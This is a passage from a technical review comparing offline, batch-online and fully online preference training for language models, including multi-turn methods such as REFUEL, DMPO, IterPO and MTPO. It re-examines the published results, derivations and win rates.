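(The paper prints an average of 5.9% for re-ranking with Qwen2.5, but the six scores behind it average 7.2%.)

Re-ranking closed half the gap for the smaller Llama model, about a third for the larger one and 60% for Qwen. That is useful, though Deng and colleagues are generous in calling the results highly comparable to online training. They estimate that re-ranking the 7B models took 2.1 times the computation of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, compared with 688 times for online DPO, hence the claim that re-ranking needs about 300 times less. Online DPO generated new replies for every pass over the data, but re-ranking also requires several replies per prompt before training, so the ratio depends on how one counts that first batch.

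Re-ranking also helps less when most of a model's likely replies are bad. When the researchers started from a model they had deliberately made toxic, re-ranking lowered its share of unsafe replies only from 48.2% to 44.1%. In the toy case, re-ranking can correct the order of A and B, but it cannot rank C unless C is among the saved replies.

### Renewing the data in rounds

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, batch-online and fully online training to see how often the data needs renewing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and separately on the opening messages of real chatbot conversations, where a reward model scored the replies.

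The mathematics columns below show the percentage of correct answers. The chat columns show results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model, here GPT-4o, compares the policy's replies with another model's.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
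| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The headings in the paper's table of chat results seem to be out of order. The figures here follow the arrangement that agrees with its other results.)

In mathematics, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on MATH500 and 3.2 on NuminaMath. An interval of 100 updates closed the gap to within the margin of error. In chat the gap was much larger, at 23.4 points on AlpacaEval and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. An interval of 10 updates closed over 90% of it on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, the same interval closed only about 40% of the gap with GPT-4o as the judge, but nearly all of it with an older version of GPT-4.

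A longer interval of 100 updates between renewals made chat training too unstable with the researchers' settings. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, so training went through all of them in 32 updates.

The small number of prompts also matters for the offline result. A full run of 1,500 updates went through the prompts about 47 times. Offline training would have reused the same replies on every pass, while the other runs had new ones. The researchers limited the damage by keeping the version with the highest reward on separate prompts. Still, offline DPO might have done better with more prompts and fewer repetitions, so the 23-point gap on AlpacaEval is probably not a fair estimate of how far it falls behind in general.

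The model being trained had written even the offline replies, so renewing them helped beyond any benefit from training on the model's own text. The gap in Swamy and colleagues' first comparison, by contrast, came mostly from replacing other models' text. A developer with an archive of old replies may see both effects. The evidence best supports having the current model write the replies and renewing them in rounds. Updating the writing model's weights after every step added little in mathematics and gave mixed results in chat.

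The size of the gap in the newest models is less certain, because the policies in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters. The prompts were also mostly single requests, such as a post to summarise or a problem to solve. Swamy and colleagues expect a wider gap in multi-turn dialogue, where planning makes good replies harder to write than to recognise, but they did not test this.

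## Does it matter which model wrote the earlier turns?

The experiments on single replies kept the conversation history fixed, so they could not show whether a dialogue model also benefits from training on its own conversations. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2024 with REFUEL ("regressing the relative future") and several simpler methods. Policies trained on their own earlier turns generally did better from the second turn onwards, but often did worse on the first. Most of the differences were small, and the training sets with newly generated histories also contained far more long conversations, which may explain part of the gain.

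### How REFUEL works

REFUEL trains on pairs of conversations that are identical up to some turn and then split. In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues built each pair in five steps:

1. They took an opening prompt from a dataset and chose a length of one to five turns at random.
2. The current policy held a conversation of that length with a simulated user.
3. They picked one of the turns at random and went back to the history just before the policy's reply.
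4. The policy wrote a second reply at that point, and the new conversation continued to the same length.
5. A reward model scored both finished conversations.

In the dinner example, the randomly chosen turn might be the one where the assistant suggested risotto. On the second attempt, the assistant might ask about other dietary restrictions instead. If the second conversation scores higher, the policy learns to favour the question over the risotto suggestion, even though the question doesn't suggest a dinner.

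Going back to an earlier turn is easy with a language model, because developers only have to give it the transcript up to that point. Generating the pairs takes more work than sampling two replies to an old history. Under the experiment's settings, an average pair needs five replies from the policy and three messages from the simulated user.

### Why the normalizing term cancels

Let Q(x,y) be the average score of the finished conversation if the policy gives reply y after history x and then carries on as usual. Gao and colleagues look for a new policy that raises this average without moving too far from the old one. As in the derivation of DPO, the best new policy has a known form:

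π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · e^(η·Q(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here η sets how far the policy may move, so it plays the role of 1/β in DPO. Solving for Q leaves the term (1/η) · ln Z(x), which is the same for every reply to one history. As in DPO, it therefore cancels when one subtracts the value of another reply y′:

Q(x,y) − Q(x,y′) = (1/η) · [ ln( π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) − ln( π_new(y′|x) / π_old(y′|x) ) ].

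Both conversations in a pair have to share a history because, with different histories, the two Z terms would differ and would not cancel.

The true Q-values are unknown, but the score of one finished conversation is a noisy estimate that is right on average. REFUEL therefore trains the policy to minimize

loss = ( (1/η) · [ ln( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) − ln( π(y′|x) / π_old(y′|x) ) ] − [ r(c) − r(c′) ] )²

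where c and c′ are the two finished conversations and r is the reward model's score. A squared loss suits noisy scores because the best prediction under it is the average.

Suppose the conversation with the risotto scores 2, the one with the question scores 3, and η is 0.5. Before any update both logarithms are 0, so the loss is (0 − (−1))² = 1. It reaches 0 when the difference between the logarithms is −0.5, so the odds of the risotto against the question are 61% of what they were. With scores of 2 and 5, the odds would have to fall to 22% of their old value. DPO would treat both cases alike, because it uses only the order of the two scores.

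Working with differences also removes the need for a critic, the extra network that estimates expected scores in PPO. Two replies might lead to conversations that score 8 and 7 on an easy topic, and 3 and 2 on a hard one. A critic has to learn that the topics differ by 5 points, while REFUEL only has to learn that one reply is 1 point better than the other in both cases.

### What the guarantee assumes

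Gao and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies produced during training comes close to any comparison policy that the data covers. In their proof, its shortfall is at most

2BH · √(ln Y / T) + H · √(C_h · C_r · ε / 2)

in which:

- H is the number of turns, and T the number of training rounds;
- Y is the number of possible replies at each turn;
- B is the most by which a reply's estimated value can differ from the average;
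- ε is the mean squared error of the fit, measured on conversations with the current policy;
- C_h is the largest ratio between the probability of a history under the comparison policy and under the current one;
- C_r is the same ratio for single replies.

The proof also assumes that training starts from a policy that chooses replies uniformly at random and uses a suitable η.

The ratio for histories can grow quickly. If the comparison policy asks a clarifying question with probability 0.9 and the current policy does so with probability 0.01, a history with one such question is 90 times as likely under the comparison policy, and a history with two is 8,100 times as likely. REFUEL can't be expected to discover a style of conversation that the current policy almost never tries, and the REFUEL paper notes that methods of this kind do not explore strategically.

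The small number of rounds also limits how much the theorem can tell us about the main experiment. For replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln Y is about 1,150, so after the experiment's two rounds the first term of the bound is about 48 × BH. If the fit is exact, the shortfall cannot exceed BH, and the first term falls below BH only after about 4,600 rounds. The experiment also began with a trained chat model, which is far from uniformly random. The theorem is a reason to think the method is sound in principle, but it does not predict the results below.

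### Five ways to choose the training data

Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with four other ways of building the training data. LT means "last turn", MT means "multi-turn", and "mixed" means old histories combined with fresh replies.

| Condition | Earlier turns | Compared replies | Reply being trained | Conversation continues afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT-OFFLINE | Dataset | Dataset | Last | No |
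| LT-MIXED | Dataset | Current policy | Last | No |
| LT-ONLINE | Current policy and simulated user | Current policy | Last | No |
| MT-MIXED | Dataset | Current policy | Any | Yes, to the end |
| REFUEL | Current policy and simulated user | Current policy | Any | Yes, to the end |

LT-MIXED is the kind of training that most of the single-reply experiments called online. LT-ONLINE changes the history as well.

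The researchers ran the first four conditions with the algorithms DPO, RLOO and REBEL. RLOO is a reinforcement-learning method that raises the probability of replies that score better than the others in their group. REBEL is the single-turn method that REFUEL is based on, and both use the same squared loss.

Every run started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the reward model ArmoRM provided the scores. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct played the user. The opening prompts came from UltraInteract, a dataset of mostly reasoning problems. After training, each policy held five-turn conversations from 500 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared them with conversations by the starting model. A win rate of 50% therefore means no improvement.

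### Fresh replies and fresh histories

The average win rates over all five turns were:

| Algorithm | Old histories, old replies (LT-OFFLINE) | Old histories, fresh replies (LT-MIXED) | Fresh histories, fresh replies (LT-ONLINE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.8 | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | 46.7 | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 44.3 | 48.0 |

For DPO, fresh replies added 5.9 points and fresh histories added another 2.0. REBEL showed a similar pattern, but with RLOO, fresh replies lowered the average and only fresh histories raised it. All three offline policies did worse on average than the starting model.

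The 5.9 points do not measure the effect of fresh replies alone. The LT-OFFLINE set had about 205,000 examples, compared with 64,100 in the other conditions, and 77% of its conversations had only one turn. The DPO runs also used a β of 0.3 with the old replies and 0.03 with the fresh ones, and the lower value let the policy trained on fresh replies move much further from the reference model.

The next table shows how many points fresh histories added at each turn, because an average over five turns hides their main effect. The last row compares REBEL-MT-MIXED with REFUEL's first round. Both methods train on any turn, continue the conversation to the end and use the same kind of loss, so they differ mainly in their histories.

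| Comparison | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn | +0.6 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +3.6 |
| RLOO, last turn | −2.2 | +5.8 | +5.0 | +6.2 | +3.6 |
| REBEL, last turn | −4.8 | +0.4 | +2.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 |
| REBEL-MT-MIXED to REFUEL, any turn | −3.7 | +0.4 | +4.0 | +5.2 | +4.8 |

In the last comparison, the policy trained on old histories had a higher win rate at turn 1 (58.3% versus 54.6%) but a lower one at turn 5 (54.6% versus 59.4%). Someone who mostly asks single questions might therefore prefer that policy.

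With 500 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points. If the errors in two win rates are independent, the difference between the win rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Most of the differences in the table are less than twice that. The standard error of a difference is probably smaller if every policy was tested on the same prompts, but these figures don't include any variation between training runs.

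All 16 differences from turn 2 onwards are positive, and they tend to be larger at turns 4 and 5. This pattern is more convincing than any single difference. The 16 differences are not independent, because turns in the same conversation are related and the last two rows use similar methods, but chance alone is still unlikely to explain them all.

### Fresh histories also meant longer conversations

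The early loss suggests that something besides who wrote the earlier assistant turns changed, since at turn 1 there are none to have a direct effect. The two kinds of training set also differed in conversation length. Long conversations were rare in the recorded data, whereas the researchers gave the simulated conversations each length from one to five turns equally often.

| | Old histories | Fresh histories |
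|---|---|---|
| Conversations with one turn | 54% | 20% |
| Conversations with five turns | 3% | 20% |
| Examples with an earlier assistant turn, when training on the last turn | 46% | 80% |
| Examples with an earlier assistant turn, when training on any turn | 28% | 54% |

(The last two rows follow from the published shares of each length. They assume that MT-MIXED and REFUEL chose among the turns of a conversation with equal probability.)

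The fresh set gave a policy much more training on later replies and less on first ones. That could improve late turns and worsen turn 1 even if it didn't matter which model wrote the earlier turns. The researchers could have separated the two effects by sampling the old conversations so that every length was equally common.

The source of the user's messages changed too. In the recorded data they came from the dataset, while in the fresh conversations they came from the same simulated user that was used in the test. Training on that user's style may have helped.

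Differences in the training settings add to the uncertainty. REBEL-MT-MIXED used an η of 1,000 and REFUEL's first round used 100, so for the same difference in score, the target change in log-odds was ten times larger under REBEL-MT-MIXED. The two REBEL runs in the last-turn comparison used the same η, and their results show the same early loss and later gain.

This bears on the Moshi study, where the selection rule also made late replies scarce. Moshi-Instruct had taken part in the recorded conversations, so its training histories were already its own. REFUEL's first round had only the same advantage, because the "current policy" that generated its data was still the starting model, before any REFUEL training. The developers could have generated and scored all of that round's conversations before training began. REFUEL therefore improved on recorded histories in that round without refreshing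 the data during training.

The second round did renew it. The average win rate rose from 56.3% to 56.6%, while the win rate at turn 5 fell from 59.4% to 58.6%. Both changes are well within the margin of error. Two rounds are too few to rule out a benefit from further renewal, but this experiment gives little evidence of one.

### How well do the claims hold up?

Gao and colleagues write that methods with fresh histories "consistently outperform" those with histories from the dataset, but their table contains an exception. With RLOO, MT-MIXED averaged 50.2%, compared with 48.0% for LT-ONLINE. Nearly all of the difference came from turn 1, where the gap was 10 points. With REBEL, both averaged 54.2%. Training on every turn of an old conversation, with credit for what follows, may therefore work about as well as training on the last turn of a new one.

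The REFUEL paper describes the baselines as getting worse over more turns while REFUEL's win rate rises. This is true of several baselines, but REBEL-LT-ONLINE's win rate rose from 55.2% at turn 1 to 57.8% at turn 5, and RLOO-LT-ONLINE's was 46.2% at both turns.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL reportedly beats Llama 3.1 70B in conversations of more than three turns. After the second round of training, the smaller model led by 57.2% to 53.0% at turn 4 and by 58.6% to 55.4% at turn 5. Those leads of 4.2 and 3.2 points are close to one standard error. The larger model was far ahead at turn 1, by 70.4% to 55.2%, and was also ahead on average over the five turns. The smaller model had also trained on conversations with the same simulated user.

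The win rates, like the Moshi ratings, compare a trained policy with the model it started from. A policy's win rate can therefore rise even as its replies get worse, if the starting model's replies get worse faster.

GPT-4 also had to compare conversations that had diverged, since each policy's replies influenced the simulated user's next question. Its instructions were to choose the dialogue with the best outputs from a human point of view, and did not include checking the answers.

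One of the published conversations shows why that could matter. The user asks for the smallest number of square tiles that will pave a room 8 m 47 cm long and 7 m 77 cm wide. If the tiles can't be cut, the largest that fit exactly are 7 cm wide, and the answer is 13,431. The REFUEL model converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm instead of 777 cm and gets 933 tiles. The simulated user doesn't object and asks about larger and larger tiles. By the fifth turn the model has given answers of 103, 92, 83 and 74, all based on the wrong width.

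Gao and colleagues use this conversation to illustrate, fairly, that REFUEL's replies are concise and build on earlier turns without repeating calculations. Brevity is useful in a long conversation, but building on earlier turns is a drawback when they contain a mistake. In the conversation with REBEL-MT-MIXED, the user questions an absurd answer of nine tiles. The model apologizes and recalculates, but the new answer is also wrong. One example can't show which policy recovers from mistakes better in general, and the win rates don't measure recovery separately.

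### When the questions are written in advance

In a second experiment, the researchers took the user's messages from recorded dialogues instead of simulating a user, and let the policy write all the assistant's turns. The user's messages stayed the same whatever the policy said.

This can make conversations odd. In one published example, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school, the model refuses, and the user replies "i guess a specific one". The user seems to be answering a question that the assistant asked in the original dialogue but this model didn't ask.

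This set-up better isolates the effect of which model wrote the earlier turns, though, because the user's messages were the same in every condition and the mix of conversation lengths appears to have been the same too. The researchers had the policy generate conversations in small batches of 32, so the training data was renewed often, and they trained only the last four layers of the network. GPT-4 judged whole dialogues, again from 500 test samples.

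| Training | Anthropic dialogues | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO-LT-MIXED | 74.5 | 67.2 |
| RLOO-LT-ONLINE | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| RLOO-MT-MIXED | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| REBEL-LT-MIXED | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| REBEL-LT-ONLINE | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| REBEL-MT-MIXED | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

When the model was trained on the last turn, fresh histories added 0.5 and 0.6 points with the two algorithms on the Anthropic dialogues, and 3.0 points with both on UltraInteract. None of these gains is clearly larger than chance would produce. They may understate the effect on later turns, because 59% of the UltraInteract dialogues and 31% of the Anthropic ones had a single question and therefore no earlier assistant turn.

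REFUEL had the highest win rate on both datasets. On the Anthropic dialogues it beat REBEL-MT-MIXED by 4.2 points, which is similar to the late-turn gains in the main experiment.

On UltraInteract the gap was 45 points, but old histories are unlikely to explain all of it. LT-MIXED also used old histories and won about 70% of the time, while MT-MIXED did badly with both algorithms and received very low scores from the reward model. Gao and colleagues do not explain why MT-MIXED did so badly. Something specific to those runs may have gone wrong, so the 45 points should not count as the benefit of fresh histories.

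Another result suggests that fresh histories helped on UltraInteract. With REBEL, the last-turn policy trained on fresh histories ended at a KL divergence of 63 from the starting model, compared with 122 for the policy trained on old ones. It also won slightly more often when GPT-4 was the judge, despite a lower reward score (0.82 against 0.93). This is consistent with training on old histories causing more overoptimization of the reward model, although a single run cannot establish it.

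### Later evidence for fresh histories

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared training on recorded histories with training on whole conversations between the policy and a simulated user. They report that interactive training did consistently better on several dialogue tasks, and better still when they first trained the simulated user on real people's messages.

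This result, from a separate group, supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion. It does not replicate the history comparison, because interactive training also changed what the policy received credit for. The reward came at the end of the conversation and depended on how the policy's last reply compared with a reference answer, so earlier replies could gain credit for leading to a good last reply. The nearest equivalent in the REFUEL experiment is the step from LT-MIXED to REFUEL, which changes both the histories and the credit.

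Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let ε_i be the average difference between the reply probabilities of the learned policy and those of the policy in the recordings at turn i, counting from 0. If the reward per turn is at most R, the total rewards of the two policies differ by at most

R · Σ (H − i) · ε_i, summed over i from 0 to H − 1.

Differences at early turns count more because they affect every later history. If ε_i is 0.1 at each turn, the bound is 1.5R for five turns and 5.5R for ten, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the bound.

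The researchers conclude that errors from training on recorded histories grow with the square of the conversation's length. The inequality does not quite show this, because it limits the difference between the learned policy and the recorded one in either direction, so a large difference could mean that the learned policy is much better. The inequality also holds for a policy trained interactively, since it does not depend on how the policy learned. The evidence that fresh histories help comes from the experiments, while the inequality shows how far two conversations can diverge.

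### When older histories work as well

A policy's own histories have a disadvantage if the feedback on them is less reliable. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, studied this in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Their models solved mathematics problems with Python or answered questions with a search engine, so they interacted with tools rather than people.

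In the usual on-policy version, the student works through the whole task and the teacher provides the action it would have taken at every step, much as in DAgger. But once the student's mistakes have led to a history very different from any the teacher would have produced, the teacher's choices may be poor.

Liao and colleagues describe two reasons the training objective can differ from the ideal one. The histories used in training can differ from the student's own, or the teacher's advice on those histories can be wrong. Using histories closer to the student's own reduces the first error but can increase the second.

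A method called ReOPD replays recorded histories from the teacher and has the student write only the next step. Like LT-MIXED, it combines old histories with fresh replies. It samples early steps more often because the student's and teacher's histories have had less time to diverge. ReOPD was more accurate than fully on-policy distillation in mathematics when the teacher was much stronger than the student, and about equally accurate on search tasks. It was also at least four times as fast per attempt and needed no tool calls during student training.

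The result shows that fresh histories are not always better. How far it applies to dialogue depends on the judge. A reward model trained on ordinary conversations could have the same weakness as the teacher when it scores replies in a strange or confused one. But a judge only has to recognize a good correction, which may be easier than writing one. ReOPD also changed how often the student trained on each step, so its gain in mathematics does not come purely from which model wrote the history.

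*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* takes an intermediate approach in software tasks. It found limits to both purely on-policy training and purely expert demonstrations, so in its method the learner starts a task and an expert finishes it. The learner's part goes out of date as training changes the learner. REFUEL's main experiment had the same problem within each round, because the policy generated all 64,100 conversations before its first update.

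*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a way to get fresh histories without simulating whole conversations. Between rounds of deployment, developers collect the current policy's conversations and score new candidate replies to those histories without generating the turns that would follow. The assistant's earlier turns therefore come from a recent policy, and developers don't need a simulated user, but they do need a way to estimate how a reply would affect later turns.

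## How can a reply be judged by the conversation that follows it?

Developers can judge a reply by letting the conversation continue and scoring the result. The finished conversations can come from a fixed dataset, from logs that developers collect between rounds of training, or from the model as it trains. Methods of all three kinds have outperformed simpler ones in most tests, but nearly all of those tests used simulated shops, negotiators or students. The benefit to real users depends on how closely the simulation resembles them.

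### When the better reply scores lower at first

In the dinner example, the assistant can suggest a dish at once or first ask about dietary restrictions. A judge who sees only the reply gives the suggestion 0.7 out of 1 and the question 0.4, because the question contains no dinner. But one guest cannot eat nuts and another is vegan, so the first suggestions turn out to be useless. Conversations that start with a suggestion end with an average score of 0.5, and those that start with the question end with 0.8. Training on the immediate scores would discourage the question, and training on the final scores would encourage it. (These numbers are invented.)

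In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) use the same choice between answering the user and asking a question to argue against turn-by-turn feedback. They think a rater can hardly tell which reply is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the assistant does next.

*CollabLLM* (2025) samples possible continuations of the conversation with a simulated user and rewards a reply based on how those continuations turn out. In a study with 201 online workers who wrote documents with an AI assistant, this training raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% on average. The comparison models tended to agree passively, while the trained model asked questions and offered suggestions.

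Final scores are noisy because the same reply can lead to a good or a bad conversation. If final scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. Averaging over n pairs of conversations reduces this to 0.42/√n. A difference of 0.3 therefore needs about 8 pairs to be two standard errors from zero, and a difference of 0.1 needs about 72.

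Longer conversations make this worse. If each turn adds independent variation, doubling the number of turns doubles the variance, and the difference of 0.3 then needs 16 pairs. But developers don't have to settle each comparison separately, because a network can average over many similar histories. REFUEL relies on this averaging when it trains on a single pair of continuations per history.

### Labelling later replies too

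If a dataset covers only the first problematic reply in each conversation, the simplest fix is to add preference pairs from later bad replies, as Wu and colleagues did in their larger dataset for Moshi. The judge had already assessed every reply, so the main extra work was writing more corrections and turning them into speech.

Developers still have to decide how many pairs to take from one conversation. If the model misunderstands a request at turn 3 and repeats the misunderstanding ten times, ten pairs from those turns would teach almost the same correction. Developers could avoid this by limiting the number of pairs per conversation and taking equal numbers from early and late turns.

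Labels on later turns cover the turns that were missing, but they don't capture the delayed consequences of a reply, because each pair still ends with the corrected reply. A judge who prefers an immediate suggestion to a useful question will make the same mistake at turn 15. The conversation histories also still come from the archive, so they are as old as it is.

### Learning from fixed pairs of conversations

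*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced DMPO, an offline method that extends DPO from pairs of replies to pairs of trajectories. A trajectory is a complete record of an attempt at a task, and each pair contains a better and a worse attempt at the same task.

In ordinary DPO, the term Z(x) cancels because both replies follow the same history. But two whole conversations share only their opening, so the Z terms of their later replies do not cancel.

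DMPO changes the penalty to get around this. It limits how far the policy moves from the reference model in its occupancy measure, d(x,y), which is the discounted frequency with which the policy reaches history x and then writes reply y. The best occupancy measure is

d_new(x,y) = d_ref(x,y) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z.

There is now one Z for all histories. A longer conversation would still include it more often, so Shi and colleagues divide each conversation's total reward by its discounted length. After that, Z cancels. The probabilities of the user's messages cancel too, since they depend only on the history. What remains is

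loss = −ln σ( β · Σ φ(t,T⁺) · ln( π(y_t⁺|x_t⁺) / π₀(y_t⁺|x_t⁺) ) − β · Σ φ(t,T⁻) · ln( π(y_t⁻|x_t⁻) / π₀(y_t⁻|x_t⁻) ) )

with φ(t,T) = γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T).

Each sum runs over the replies in one conversation, with T replies in total and t counting from 0. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights φ for a conversation with five replies are:

| Discount factor | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
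|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Close to 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

DMPO gives early replies the most weight. Even with almost no discounting, the last of 20 replies gets only a twentieth of the first one's weight. DMPO can credit a reply for delayed consequences, and it does train on late turns, but this weighting makes it an odd choice for a model whose main problem is how it behaves late in a conversation. It also leaves the conversation histories fixed.

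The derivation is inexact because it assumes the policy can freely set how often each history occurs. In a conversation, the earlier replies and the user's reactions determine that frequency. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal solution may be unattainable and describe their loss as a good approximation.

DMPO was tested on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. The preferred trajectories were an expert's attempts, and the rejected ones came from a model fine-tuned on the expert's attempts. When the rejected attempts included repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat DPO in 8 of 10 comparisons across two models. Most gains were small, and the largest was on the shopping task, where Llama 2 7B's average reward was 0.666 with DMPO and 0.641 with DPO. On familiar household tasks, the same model scored 0.433 with DMPO and 0.474 with DPO.

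After the researchers removed the noisy attempts, DMPO scored 0.701 on shopping and 0.724 on familiar science tasks. ETO, which repeatedly collects new attempts and trains on them with DPO, scored 0.698 and 0.685. So a better loss on fixed data did at least as well as ordinary DPO on fresh data. DPO's results also fell quickly as the rejected attempts became longer, while DMPO's held up. This is encouraging for long conversations, but the long attempts in that test were noisy.

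*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applied DMPO to agents that work in a computer terminal, but neither study tested it in dialogue. Dialogue also poses a practical difficulty, because a real user has each conversation only once and an archive therefore rarely contains two complete conversations with the same opening. Poor rejected examples are another risk, since *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* found that, without valid ones, DPO and a similar method could make a policy worse at moving around a grid and steering a racing car.

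### Turning a conversation into single-reply problems

*Iterative Policy Optimization* takes the batch-online route. Its method, IterPO, repeats four steps:

1. Developers deploy the current policy and record its conversations and their outcomes.
2. They label every reply with the outcome that eventually followed, discounted for each turn in between.
3. They train a network to predict this label from the history and the reply.
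4. They run ordinary single-turn GRPO with the network as the reward model, then deploy the new policy.

In the dinner example, the network would learn to assign the suggestion a value of about 0.5 and the question a value of about 0.8. With a discount of 0.9 for one extra turn, the question's value would be 0.72, still higher than the suggestion's.

A theorem supports the use of single-turn training. If the new policy's reply at every history has at least as high an expected outcome as the old policy's when the old policy writes all later replies, then the new policy is at least as good over whole conversations. By assumption, replacing only the old policy's first reply cannot lower the expected outcome. Replacing the second reply as well cannot lower it either, and the same argument applies at every later turn.

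The guarantee requires accurate predictions. Those predictions assume the old policy will write the later replies, so they become outdated as the policy changes, which is one reason to collect another round of data. Like REFUEL, IterPO learns little about replies the policy almost never tries. *Iterative Policy Optimization* suggests having the model vary its tone, length or use of emoji while developers collect data. The outcomes would then come from a different policy, and developers would have to correct for that.

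IterPO was tested on six negotiation tasks. Qwen2.5 7B played both sides, but only one side learned. Each of the four rounds produced 400 conversations. The table shows average discounted rewards in new scenarios.

| Task | Before training | Single-turn GRPO | KTO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
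| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Project with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Single-turn GRPO treated each turn as a separate problem. KTO marked the model's messages as good or bad according to whether the conversation ended in a deal. Looking ahead helped most when the two sides could trade several things, and hardly at all when they negotiated only a price. KTO outperformed the other methods in the negotiations over camping supplies.

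IterPO's conversations also became shorter. The discount directly rewards this, since a deal worth 1 counts as 0.81 on turn 3 and 0.59 on turn 6. However, the undiscounted rewards also rose in all six tasks. The model learned to ask about its partner's priorities and to propose a complete deal sooner. In the two tasks with the most varied bargaining, it conceded issues worth little to it in return for gains on others.

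Of the three problems, IterPO most directly addresses outdated histories and delayed consequences. It also covers later turns, because every recorded reply becomes an example. Its main limitation is that it needs a measurable outcome. A negotiation ends in a price or a division of goods, but a chat about a novel has no obvious equivalent. The first policy must also succeed often enough to provide a useful signal, and outcomes are harder to predict when a conversation is long or could go many ways.

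### Comparing new conversations during training

Lang and colleagues' method, MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization), works online. The current policy holds two complete conversations from the same opening, and a preference model estimates the probability that a judge would prefer one to the other. The researchers train this model beforehand on a fixed set of comparisons.

For each reply y to a history x, MTPO estimates a value Q(x,y). This is the probability that the finished conversation would beat another conversation by the current policy, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The other conversation starts from the opening and may never reach history x. A reply therefore has to improve on how the policy's conversations usually go, as well as on the alternatives at that turn. The update is

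π_new(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(αη) · π_old(y|x)^(1−αη) · e^(η·Q(x,y))

where α sets the pull towards the reference model π₀ and η sets the size of the step. If the clarifying question has a value of 0.7 and the immediate suggestion 0.4, a step with η = 1 and a negligible α multiplies the odds of the question by e^0.3, or 1.35.

MTPO does not assume that every conversation has a single score. Judges' preferences can form a circle, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce. For example, judges might prefer concise conversations to detailed ones, detailed ones to friendly ones, and friendly ones to concise ones, each with a probability of two thirds. A policy that uses each style a third of the time would win exactly half its comparisons against any one of them. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, which here means that no other policy can beat it more than half the time.

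Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO approaches the unique equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. After t updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium policy and the current one is at most

32 · H · M² / (α² · (t + 1))

where H is the number of turns and M is a limit on the size of the Q-values. With 10 turns, α = 0.1 and M = 1, it takes about 32,000 updates to bring this bound down to 1. The proof also applies to a version that stores a separate probability for every reply to every history. The neural network version uses approximate values and leaves out one of the stabilizing terms.

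In the Education Dialogue experiment, the policy played a teacher and another model played a student. The teacher didn't know whether the student preferred discussion, lectures or practical activities. In one sample conversation, the teacher insisted on lecturing about the periodic table to a student who wanted to discuss it, and the student ended up overwhelmed. Gemini Ultra generated the original dialogues and labelled pairs of conversations using criteria such as clear explanations and active participation.

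The single-turn baseline learned from comparisons of two replies at every turn, while the multi-turn methods learned from comparisons of whole conversations. Multi-turn RLHF used a reward model, and MTPO-τ, a variant of MTPO, compared the policy's conversations with those of a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method in each row.

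| Comparison | 770M parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF against the starting model | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against the starting model | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| MTPO-τ against the starting model | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

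(The paper's table gives the 95.1% result in both directions, and the reverse figure implies 93.1%.)

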